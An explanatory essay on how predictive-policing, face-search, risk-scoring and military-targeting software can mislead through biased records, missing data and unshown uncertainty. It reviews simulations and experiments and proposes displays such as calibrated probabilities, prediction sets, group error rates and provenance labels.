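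Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran a commercial algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. The algorithm came from PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police forces and had published its method. The method borrows from earthquake models, and each crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same area. Lum and Isaac noted which squares of the map the algorithm would have picked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

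Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm mostly picked places that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

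That disparity came from the old records alone. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares then grew.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically with an urn. The urn contains one red ball for every record from district A and one black ball for every record from district B. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour.

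When crime is equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red balls and 40 others at the start, the red share averages 60% and usually settles between 50% and 70%. On average, patrolling in proportion to the records therefore neither widens nor corrects the gap, whereas always patrolling the district with more records widens it.

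In the urn model, if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. With a difference this small, the shift is very slow. The larger count grows roughly as the smaller one to the power of 1.1, so two districts that started with 100 records each would need over three trillion records to reach a 90–10 split. Larger differences in crime produce that split much sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland regions with the most records, removing 1% of the balls after every round to imitate the expiry of old data. Within 1,000 days the patrols converged on one region, which should have received 57% of them.

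Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the reports come in no matter where officers are. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that region a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct 57%. They also propose a correction. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the police should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol's forecasts back to roughly the correct split. However, the correction assumes that discoveries and reports track true crime in every district, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

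### Victim reports and later simulations

PredPol objected that Lum and Isaac had tested a use it did not sell. It told Mic, for *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it leaves out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, and it has also said that it doesn't use arrest data. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records included incidents without an arrest, and that residents' reporting of crime also varies between neighbourhoods. Other critics said that people may take drugs away from home. Lum answered that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, that most drug use happens indoors, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where users live.

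A stronger objection is that patrols may deter crime and add few records. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. If patrols generally add so few records, the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed is far too high, and the loop is weak.

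Victim reports can also bias predictions, because reporting rates differ between districts. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, using a survey in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They left out crimes discovered by police, so patrols could not affect the data. A model similar to PredPol's still gave Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, only about 20% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126%. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors, which suggests that they came from the data rather than the model.

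Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number. But the adjusted forecasts often picked the wrong squares, because a district average doesn't show which streets the unreported crimes happened on. Nobody can assume which communities report least, either. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a black offender and a black victim had the highest reporting rate.

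Police also concentrated patrols on crime hot spots before they had forecasting software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary maps of crime density over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. The older method had feedback loops too. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread in all eight. They shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and towards White ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes.

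These simulations show that gaps in records are enough to misdirect patrols under stated assumptions. They also let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the type of crime in Baltimore. They can't measure how biased a deployed system is, because each needs a stand-in for the true crime rate. Semsar and colleagues, for instance, treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and left out deterrence. Supervisors may also ignore a forecast. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders studied real policing in Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have relied on equally skewed records.

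### Putting a number on silence

Sometimes the absence of a record is itself evidence, and its strength depends on data coverage. Before a strike, staff may look for a building in a register of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, and find nothing. Suppose that 2% of the buildings in the area are protected, and that the register lists 80% of those and nothing else. Out of 10,000 buildings, 200 are protected and 160 of them are on the register. Of the 9,840 unlisted buildings, 40 are protected, so an unlisted building has about a 0.4% chance of being a protected site. With a base rate of r and coverage of c, the formula is:

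chance that an unlisted building is protected = r(1 − c) / (1 − rc)

If nobody updated the register for this area and it lists none of the local sites, c is zero and the chance that the building is protected stays at 2%. The search result looks the same with good coverage or none unless the screen also shows the coverage, which could change the decision. If a wrongful strike does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the H / (H + B) rule requires 99% certainty that the building is not protected. That certainty is 99.6% with good coverage but only 98% with none, which falls short of the requirement.

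A register that lists 80% of protected buildings overall can also list a much smaller share of some types. Suppose that 20% of former barracks are now schools or clinics, and that the register lists only half of those. An unlisted former barracks then has an 11% chance of being protected, and it is the sort of building that software might nominate as a target.

The same formula works for a laptop that has raised no alerts. If 1% of laptops have an intruder and the monitoring software detects 90% of intruders, having no alerts lowers the chance that this laptop has an intruder from 1% to about 0.1%.

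### Old records, blank fields and poor images

A record on the screen can also be missing information, because it leaves out everything that has happened since its date. If 5% of barracks change use every year, ten-year-old labels are still right for only about 60% of them, however certain the analysts were when they wrote them. A police file may show an arrest but not the later acquittal, or keep a custody photograph after the case has ended.

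Models go out of date as well. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes military systems trained on earlier operations that encounter new places and tactics. In its invented example, an enemy adopts a new camouflage pattern, and the software warns the analyst that the vehicle looks unlike anything in its training data. The paper proposes showing this kind of uncertainty, which more data could reduce, separately from uncertainty due to chance. The software needs an image to give such a warning, so it could not alert the analyst to a vehicle inside a barn.

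Blank fields are dangerous when software treats them as zero. Someone who has just moved from another force's area may have no entry for previous arrests, and a risk tool that interprets the blank as "none" will score them too low. In a strike plan, an empty field for the number of civilians in a building could lead to an estimate that no civilians are there. Storing "unknown" as a separate value prevents the mistake, as long as the calculation doesn't convert it to zero.

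A poor image is a record with missing details. Darkness may hide everyone's face equally, in which case the time of day explains why details are missing. A burglar may also pull up a hood to hide the details that would identify him. In both cases, face-matching software can still return a list of candidates, ranked on whatever features remain. Sharpening the image with AI doesn't recover the missing details, since the software fills the gaps with details typical of other people's faces.

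## Ways to show uncertainty, bias and data gaps

A face search returns a ranked list whether the picture is sharp or blurred, so the list alone doesn't show how far to trust it. Designers can add that information as a number, a phrase or a set of possible answers. They can also change the order in which people see information and make decisions. Most of these methods need test cases with known answers or records of where the data came from, but a display built without either can look as authoritative as one built with them.

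### Scores, probabilities and ranges

The easiest option is to show the number that the software already produces. An image classifier typically gives each possible label a value between 0 and 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the last step of the calculation only rescales the network's output to fit that range. That step does not compare the values with how often the labels are right.

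The meaning of a raw score also changes with the conditions. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold using clear mugshots and then blurred or shrank the pictures. As quality fell, the system came to recognise fewer than 2% of the people in the database as being there. An operator who saw only the score and the threshold would have concluded that almost none of them were on file.

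Calibration replaces the score with a probability. Developers run the software on cases with known answers that it did not train on, compare scores with outcomes and fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. If outputs with a score of 0.9 were right 70% of the time, the screen shows 70%, which the user can compare with the probability required to act. The test cases have to resemble the real ones, so a curve fitted to daytime drone images may be wrong at dusk. A face search also needs an assumption about how likely the culprit is to be in the database.

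For a quantity, such as the number of people in a building, the equivalent is a range. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, part of the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit for British government analysts, recommends ranges because a single figure suggests too much precision. It also advises analysts to say how often the true value should fall inside the range, and not to present a range as final if it leaves out large uncertainties. For example, a software estimate of "three to nine people" based on phone signals omits any children without phones.

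### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* argues that likelihood ratios are the best way to convey confidence in a face comparison in court. To calculate one, a laboratory collects comparison scores for many pairs of images of the same person and many pairs of images of different people. If scores close to 0.7 occur in 2% of the same-person pairs and 0.01% of the different-person pairs, a score of 0.7 has a likelihood ratio of 200.

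Converting a similarity score into a likelihood ratio takes a large amount of data that match the case in image quality and demographic group, according to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023). A ratio calculated from passport photographs is a poor guide to a doorbell picture. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) explains that a score-based ratio also loses information, because it reflects how similar two items are but not how typical their features are. For example, two faces that share a rare scar might get the same score as two ordinary faces, although the scar is much stronger evidence.

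A likelihood ratio also requires the reader to supply the base rate. That suits a courtroom, where the expert should not decide how likely the defendant is to be guilty, but an investigator could easily mistake the ratio for the odds of guilt. In the earlier hypothetical search of 10 million records, the software was 900,000 times more likely to match the culprit than any given innocent person, yet each candidate had only a 4% chance of being the culprit.

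### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts rarely have enough similar cases to calculate a probability, so they estimate one and choose a term for it from a fixed scale. Britain's scale, the probability yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for British analysts. The American scale appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

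| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
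| Almost certain | 95% to below 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scales are similar enough to cause confusion between allies. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, and none of them covers exactly 50%.

Both countries separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how sound the basis for the estimate is. Two analysts might both judge that a building is "likely" to be a command post, one from last night's video and the other from a single month-old report. But one new photograph could overturn the second judgement. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex or fast-changing the situation is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a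 likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could take "high confidence" to mean "highly likely".

The American rules grew partly out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate contained confidence language that nobody had explained. Congress then demanded better caveats, and a 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence and the basis for it. Under the current version, analysts should also describe how complete and how old their sources are, note gaps in their knowledge and, where appropriate, identify what would change their estimate. The directive excludes purely law enforcement information, so it does not apply to an ordinary police face search.

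Verbal scales are too coarse for some decisions. In the earlier example of a strike that required 99% certainty that a building was not a protected site, the certainty was 99.6% with a good register and 98% with an empty one. Both count as "almost certain" on the British scale, but only the first meets the requirement. PHIA prefers words because a figure such as 55% would make most judgements look more precise than they are. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit recommends numbers, since people interpret phrases like "very likely" differently, but makes an exception for scales the audience already knows. When software produces a properly calibrated probability, PHIA's reason for leaving out the number mostly no longer applies, and the screen can show both, as in "likely (about 65%)".

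### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of answers that should include the true one at a chosen rate. For example, if the developers of a model that labels vehicles in drone images accept a 10% error rate, its prediction sets should include the true label 90% of the time. The usual way to build them is conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes in four steps.

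1. Set aside 99 images that the model did not train on and whose correct labels are known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each image a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the model did. A simple choice is 1 minus the value that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The position is the number of cases plus one, times the target rate: 100 × 0.9 = 90. (If the result is not a whole number, round it up.)
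4. For a new image, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the list includes every label to which the model gives a value of at least 0.3. For an image with values of 0.48 for "rocket launcher", 0.35 for "fuel tanker" and 0.17 for "bus", the list is "rocket launcher or fuel tanker". A commander who would otherwise have seen only "rocket launcher" now has a reason to ask for another picture.

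If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true label is in the set. This guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the sets may then be too long to be useful.

The 90% is an average over many images and many possible calibration samples. With one sample of 99, the long-run rate could easily be 87% or 93%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes describe the guarantee as "personalised", as if it held for each single case. They also note that the set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so a commander who requires 90% confidence before acting can't tell whether "rocket launcher or fuel tanker" meets that threshold.

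Prediction sets can contain the right label much less often for a subgroup than on average. If they contain it for 95% of 900 daytime images but only 45% of 100 night images, the overall rate is still 90%. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but they need enough cases in each. With a 10% error target and fewer than nine cases in a group, the formula has no valid cut-off and the set must include every label. More elaborate methods can fail less visibly. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for Alzheimer's disease, found that one form of separate calibration shrank the predicted range for a rare subgroup to as little as a fifth of the normal width while missing the subgroup's true values. Equal coverage, where sets contain the right label equally often for every group, is not necessarily fair either. In an experiment with people using prediction sets,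 *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that equalising coverage made outcomes more unequal between groups, possibly because groups that were harder to predict needed larger sets.

The argument about ranks also fails when conditions change, because new images no longer resemble the calibration cases. If an enemy repaints its launchers, the true rate can fall far below 90% while the screen still shows 90%.

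A set also can't include an answer that the software doesn't know. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that coverage can fall short of its target by as much as the probability that the true answer is new. If half of all culprits are missing from a face database, no list drawn from it can include the culprit more than half the time. They address this by testing whether the case could belong to a category missing from the data and, if so, adding a placeholder to the set. A face search could then return "one of these three people, or someone not in the database".

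### Error rates by group

The most useful figures about bias are the error rates for each group at the threshold the force uses. Suppose a supplier runs 2,000 test searches per group for people who are not in the database. At a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly returns someone in 20 searches (1%) for one group and 80 (4%) for another. If the force later lowers its threshold to 0.5, it needs new figures.

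The screen also has to show what the errors are a share of. If each of those searches compares a face with 100,000 records, the same 80 errors amount to 4% of searches but fewer than one in two million comparisons. Neither figure is the precision, which suppliers can't calculate without knowing how the force will use the system.

Small tests can hide large errors. A group with no wrong matches in 50 searches could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. Error rates also depend on image quality. Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which systems that were almost perfect on good images returned false positives in more than 20% of searches when the images were poor, with substantial differences between groups.

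The Home Office had the National Physical Laboratory test the algorithm intended for Britain's new national face-matching service, and summarises the results in its *accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). To choose the right figure from any such test, however, someone has to decide which group a stranger in a blurred picture belongs to. Showing the rates for all groups avoids an automatic guess and lets the operator see how much the choice of group changes the rate.

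### Labels for missing and old data

A provenance label records where information came from and its limits. It can state the data coverage, the quality of any image, which fields are blank and what nobody searched. It should also give the date when someone last checked the information's accuracy, because "updated yesterday" might mean only that a clerk corrected a spelling in a record that nobody had checked for ten years.

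The screen should show either "checked, none found" or "not checked" instead of a blank field, so that a custody officer knows when to ask other forces about previous arrests. A system can also list whole databases that were not searched. Similarly, if a security tool reports no sign of an intruder but shows that it received no logs from 40 servers, an analyst can look at those servers before closing the case.

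Software such as the open-source OFIQ can automatically score image quality or give verdicts on particular criteria, but without a guaranteed error rate, according to *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026). A simple physical measure, such as the number of pixels between the eyes, can be easier to interpret. In the worst images that Pangelinan and colleagues tested, that distance was only about five pixels.

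Labels can fail by being wrong or too long. A coverage figure is itself an estimate, and the label should read "unknown" if nobody has a basis for one. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit advises against long lists of caveats. It recommends starting with the two or three that most affect the decision and explaining what they mean for it.

### Changing the order of work

Some designs change what people do as well as what they see. A face recognition interface can hide the software's scores and shuffle the candidates until the operator has recorded an opinion on each face, so the operator can't simply agree with the top-ranked one. The opinion is still only partly independent, because the software has already picked faces that look like the culprit. A hurried operator may also click anything to unlock the scores. Security analysts with hundreds of alerts per shift would have time for this step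 only before serious actions, such as shutting down a server.

A system can also block a request for an arrest until the investigator has entered corroborating evidence. A good question for the form is whether that evidence would exist if nobody had run the search. Phone records would, but a line-up held because of the search would not. In practice, though, investigators may write "other intelligence" in the box, or enter the output of another AI tool that used the same picture.

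A second review works best if the reviewer doesn't know what the first reviewer decided. If each wrongly accepts one lookalike in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 100. The true figure is probably higher, since a very close lookalike can fool them both. A reviewer who sees the first verdict and copies it adds no protection.

A system that withholds weak results needs a rule for identifying them, and a fixed threshold is a poor rule when image quality varies. Pangelinan and colleagues propose running ten separately trained versions of a face matcher and reporting a name only if all ten rank the same person first. With the worst images, this method reported a name in 28–46% of searches for people in the database and 2–3% of searches for people who weren't. It made more false reports with clear images, naming someone in 6–8% of searches for people who weren't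 in the database. If only one search in ten were for someone in the database, over a third of the names reported from clear images would be wrong. The ten versions also shared their design and training data, so they may make the same mistakes. All the people in the test were Black men.

A system that withholds a result should also show the reason. If an image is too poor to search, the system should display "image too poor to search" rather than "no match", which could lead an investigator to conclude that the culprit has no record.

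### Chained tools and written summaries

Uncertainty often disappears when one tool passes its answer to another. A camera might read a muddy number plate as ending in B with 60% probability and in 8 with 40%. If it sends only the more likely reading to the vehicle register, the register returns one owner's name with no sign of doubt. The camera could instead send both readings with their probabilities, and the investigator would see two possible owners. In a longer chain of tools, the possibilities can multiply quickly, so designers have to decide which ones to drop and record that they dropped them.

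Errors accumulate when one AI tool's output feeds the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time when its input is right, all three are right only 73% of the time, but the screen may show the last tool's 90%. The problem is becoming more relevant to the police. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that researchers led by Northumbria University counted 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales. The researchers warned that each tool in a chain may carry forward and compound earlier errors, and called for research into chaining.

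For national security, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) proposes simplifying the information in stages. Analysts would reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one rating that informs the usual probability term and confidence statement. Ministers would get a plain-language report, with technical details available on request. A single rating is easy to read but hides the source of any weakness, so someone deciding what to check next would need the details.

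Language models can also remove caveats when they rewrite text. For example, a model could shorten a case file's "Possible facial recognition match. Image quality poor. No other evidence." to "Facial recognition linked the suspect to the scene", which leaves out every reason for doubt. A caveat is easy to lose when it is in a separate sentence or an annex, which is a drawback of ODNI's rule about separate sentences. People drop caveats too, and the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit warns that only the central numbers may remain as results pass upwards.

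*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a workshop on language models in policing that academics, police and the UK Home Office held in November 2025. In one test case, an officer takes over an investigation and asks a chatbot to summarise the files. A participant warned that an error in such a summary would persist after the handover. The workshop gathered opinions and did not measure how often summaries lose caveats.

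Standard measures of summary quality may not detect the loss of words that express uncertainty. ROUGE, one such measure, scores how much of a reference text a summary captures, so a summary that omits the word "possible" can score almost as well as one that keeps it. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that evaluators give more weight to errors that could do serious harm. They also suggest writing video summaries as time-stamped bullet points, which an officer can check against the recording, rather than as a polished story. "You'd rather have the points than an essay," one participant said. The wording should describe events without interpreting them. For example, a summary should report when a man entered the room, not that he entered "suspiciously".

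A stronger safeguard would keep the main caveats out of the model's control. The software could copy the match probability, image quality and corroboration status unchanged from the original record and attach them to every summary. This works only for caveats stored as separate fields.

Some kinds of uncertainty can't sensibly be expressed as a number. A transcript may correctly record "I'll kill him" without showing whether the speaker was joking, and labelling it "80% threat" would suggest a precision that nobody has. *Beyond Quantification* (Flynn, 2025) summarises a proposal by Delacroix and colleagues that professions themselves should decide how AI expresses this kind of uncertainty. The police, for example, might agree on a phrase such as "meaning depends on context; listen to the recording".

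### A face-search report, before and after

Suppose the earlier hypothetical search of 10 million records produces this report: "Candidate 1. Similarity 0.91. Strong match. Verified." This wording encourages the investigator to treat the candidate as the culprit, although "verified" means only that an operator thought the faces looked alike. A redesigned report would drop "strong match" and "verified", state that 0.91 is not a probability, and add the following lines.

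| Added line | Decision it could change |
|---|---|
| About 4 in 100 candidates from such searches are the right person if the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, or 2 in 100 if that chance is 20% | Whether to contact the candidate or only check existing files |
| Evidence that does not depend on this search: none recorded | Whether a supervisor approves a visit or an arrest |
| False matches per million comparisons at this threshold: 1 for group A, 10 for group B | Whether even a file check is justified, if the person in the picture belongs to group B |
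| Doorbell camera; 14 pixels between the eyes; mouth covered | Whether to look for better footage first |
| Database photograph taken in March 2017; outcome of that arrest not checked | Whether to get a newer photograph, and whether to mention the arrest in a warrant application |
| Not searched: passport photographs, foreign police records | Whether to keep looking for other suspects |
| First operator, before seeing the score: possible match. Second operator, working separately: cannot tell | Whether to pass the candidate to an investigator at all |

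The first two lines belong at the top in large type because they limit what the investigator may do next. The others can go underneath, unless one alone is bad enough to change the decision. The 50% is probably the least reliable entry, so the first line also shows the result for 20%.

Many American face-search reports already include a warning that a match is not a positive identification. The same warning applies to a candidate with a 4% chance of being the culprit and to one with a 90% chance, so it can't help an investigator tell them apart.

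## Laboratory experiments with members of the public

An investigator might use or ignore the extra lines in a redesigned face-search report. Researchers usually test such displays on members of the public, whom they recruit online and pay a few dollars for up to an hour's work. Participants judge cases with known answers using different displays, and the researchers count the mistakes. Such experiments are much harder to run with police officers, and nobody can repeat a real arrest to see what would have happened with a different screen.

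### The average effect of adding AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. The main comparisons were between people with AI, people alone and AI alone, so they mostly measured the effect of showing people an AI's output rather than its limits.

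The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, so the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse by 0.23 than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. One possible reason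 for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

Experiments that showed the AI's confidence did not have significantly better results than those that didn't, and neither did experiments that showed explanations. The experiments also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a modest benefit.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to search for studies and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained its answers, although this comparison was exploratory. The older analysis is a closer match for a police risk score because the newer one excludes simple predictive models.

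### Confidence in each answer

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made a guess and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, for example 7 times out of 10. The experiment therefore tested the effect of disclosing a limit of the AI as well as the effect of its advice.

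People who saw the AI's confidence figures used its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them used it about equally often at every level. Showing the figures did not significantly improve final accuracy. The AI was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%, and the same cases were difficult for both. When low confidence led people to use their own judgement instead, it was no better than the AI's. Such figures are more likely to help someone who has information the software lacks, like the officer who recognises a suspect's tattoo. With only nine people in each of its eight versions, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

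People can make more accurate decisions with an AI without learning when to trust it. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Showing people the AI's accuracy or explanations improved their decisions, but it also made them more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them trust it more will raise their accuracy.

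Information about overall accuracy can also have too little effect. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 50%, or 49% when an explanation was added. People who were more confident beforehand were less likely to accept an answer that conflicted with their own, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point on the confidence scale.

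The format used to show uncertainty also matters, though no format has been best in every case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies, and participants saw its uncertainty as either decimal numbers or traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

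In one of these, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and had a yellow light, while the correct one scored 0.24 and had a red light. Of the participants who saw numbers, 96% answered correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw traffic lights. In the other, the replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, so both had a yellow light. Here 88% of the traffic-light group answered correctly, compared with 66% of the numbers group. The equal colours may have led people to read both replies properly, whereas the numbers still showed one reply scoring higher. The boundary a designer sets between red and yellow can therefore matter as much as the choice between colours and numbers.

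Everyone in that experiment saw some form of uncertainty, so we can't tell from it whether disclosing uncertainty is better than not disclosing it. Markus and colleagues could not explain why the numerical group also did better on a third email, and the emails may have differed in difficulty.

### A missing detail

Zhang and colleagues also told half their participants that the AI did not use marital status, the most informative detail. The screen marked marital status as extra information for the participant. This is the closest that any of these experiments came to disclosing missing data, and it made no significant difference to how often people relied on the AI. That was reasonable, since leaving out marital status reduced the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

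A detail missing from every case also differs from a gap in one person's file, such as missing records of arrests by another force. The experiment with Colombian police captains, many of whom failed to correct for unreported crime, was closer to the second problem.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set conveys uncertainty by including more answers when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets with 450 people. Participants identified objects in briefly displayed photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third worked alone, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct answer about equally often, and told participants how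 often that was.

People shown prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three-answer lists. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people shown the lists. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, depending on the task, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer options. The advantage was largest when the set contained a single answer, which is when the model was most certain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people can use a model's confident answers than that long sets make people more careful.

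No participant saw only the model's top answer, with or without a probability, so the experiment can't show whether a commander would decide better with "rocket launcher or fuel tanker" than with "rocket launcher, 50% likely". Hullman and colleagues argue that it is unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty, or even how a person can best use one. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the people who had its prediction sets.

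Prediction sets did not help equally in every case. People who used them tended to do worse than people alone on photographs of objects that the model often misidentified, such as bandages and buckets. A follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, measured how much the improvement in accuracy differed between groups. If prediction sets raise accuracy by 10 percentage points for one group and 2 for another, the disparity is 8 points. The study recommends making the average set about the same length for each group, because length affected people's accuracy more than coverage did. For a face search, this could mean accepting that the list contains the right person less often for some groups, which a police force would find difficult to defend.

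### Risk scores and race

A risk score can affect decisions about different groups unequally even if the software treats them alike. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people saw profiles of real American defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a risk score, but no information about its errors or bias, so the experiment tested only the effect of showing a score.

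The score made people more accurate. The false positive rate, counting estimates of 50% or more as predictions of a violation, fell from 17.7% to 14.8%. The software alone achieved 10.1%. To measure how much the score affected people, Green and Chen used this formula, where c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

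If people estimate 30% without the score and 35% after seeing a score of 40%, the score's influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its average influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. Participants estimated above the score 30% of the time for black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

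Race was not the only reason, because participants tended to go above the score for people with more previous arrests and convictions, and black defendants had more of these on average. The software had already counted these arrests and convictions in the score. Evidence about race from similar experiments is mixed. *Do I Look Like a Criminal? (2020)* notes that Dressel and Farid, who compared people's predictions with an algorithm's, found no effect of race on human judgement.

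In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared five ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people. One display listed the factors that had raised or lowered the score, which might have stopped people from counting a criminal record twice. This display did not improve accuracy compared with the score alone, and participants still departed from the score in ways that disadvantaged black defendants.

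Asking people for their own estimate before they saw the score closed 60% of the gap in prediction quality between unaided people and the software, compared with 46% when the score appeared immediately. It also reduced the racial difference in how far people departed from the score, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. The reported fall in the score's unequal influence was larger, but that comparison is less reliable because the baseline was each participant's own first estimate in one condition and a group average in the other.

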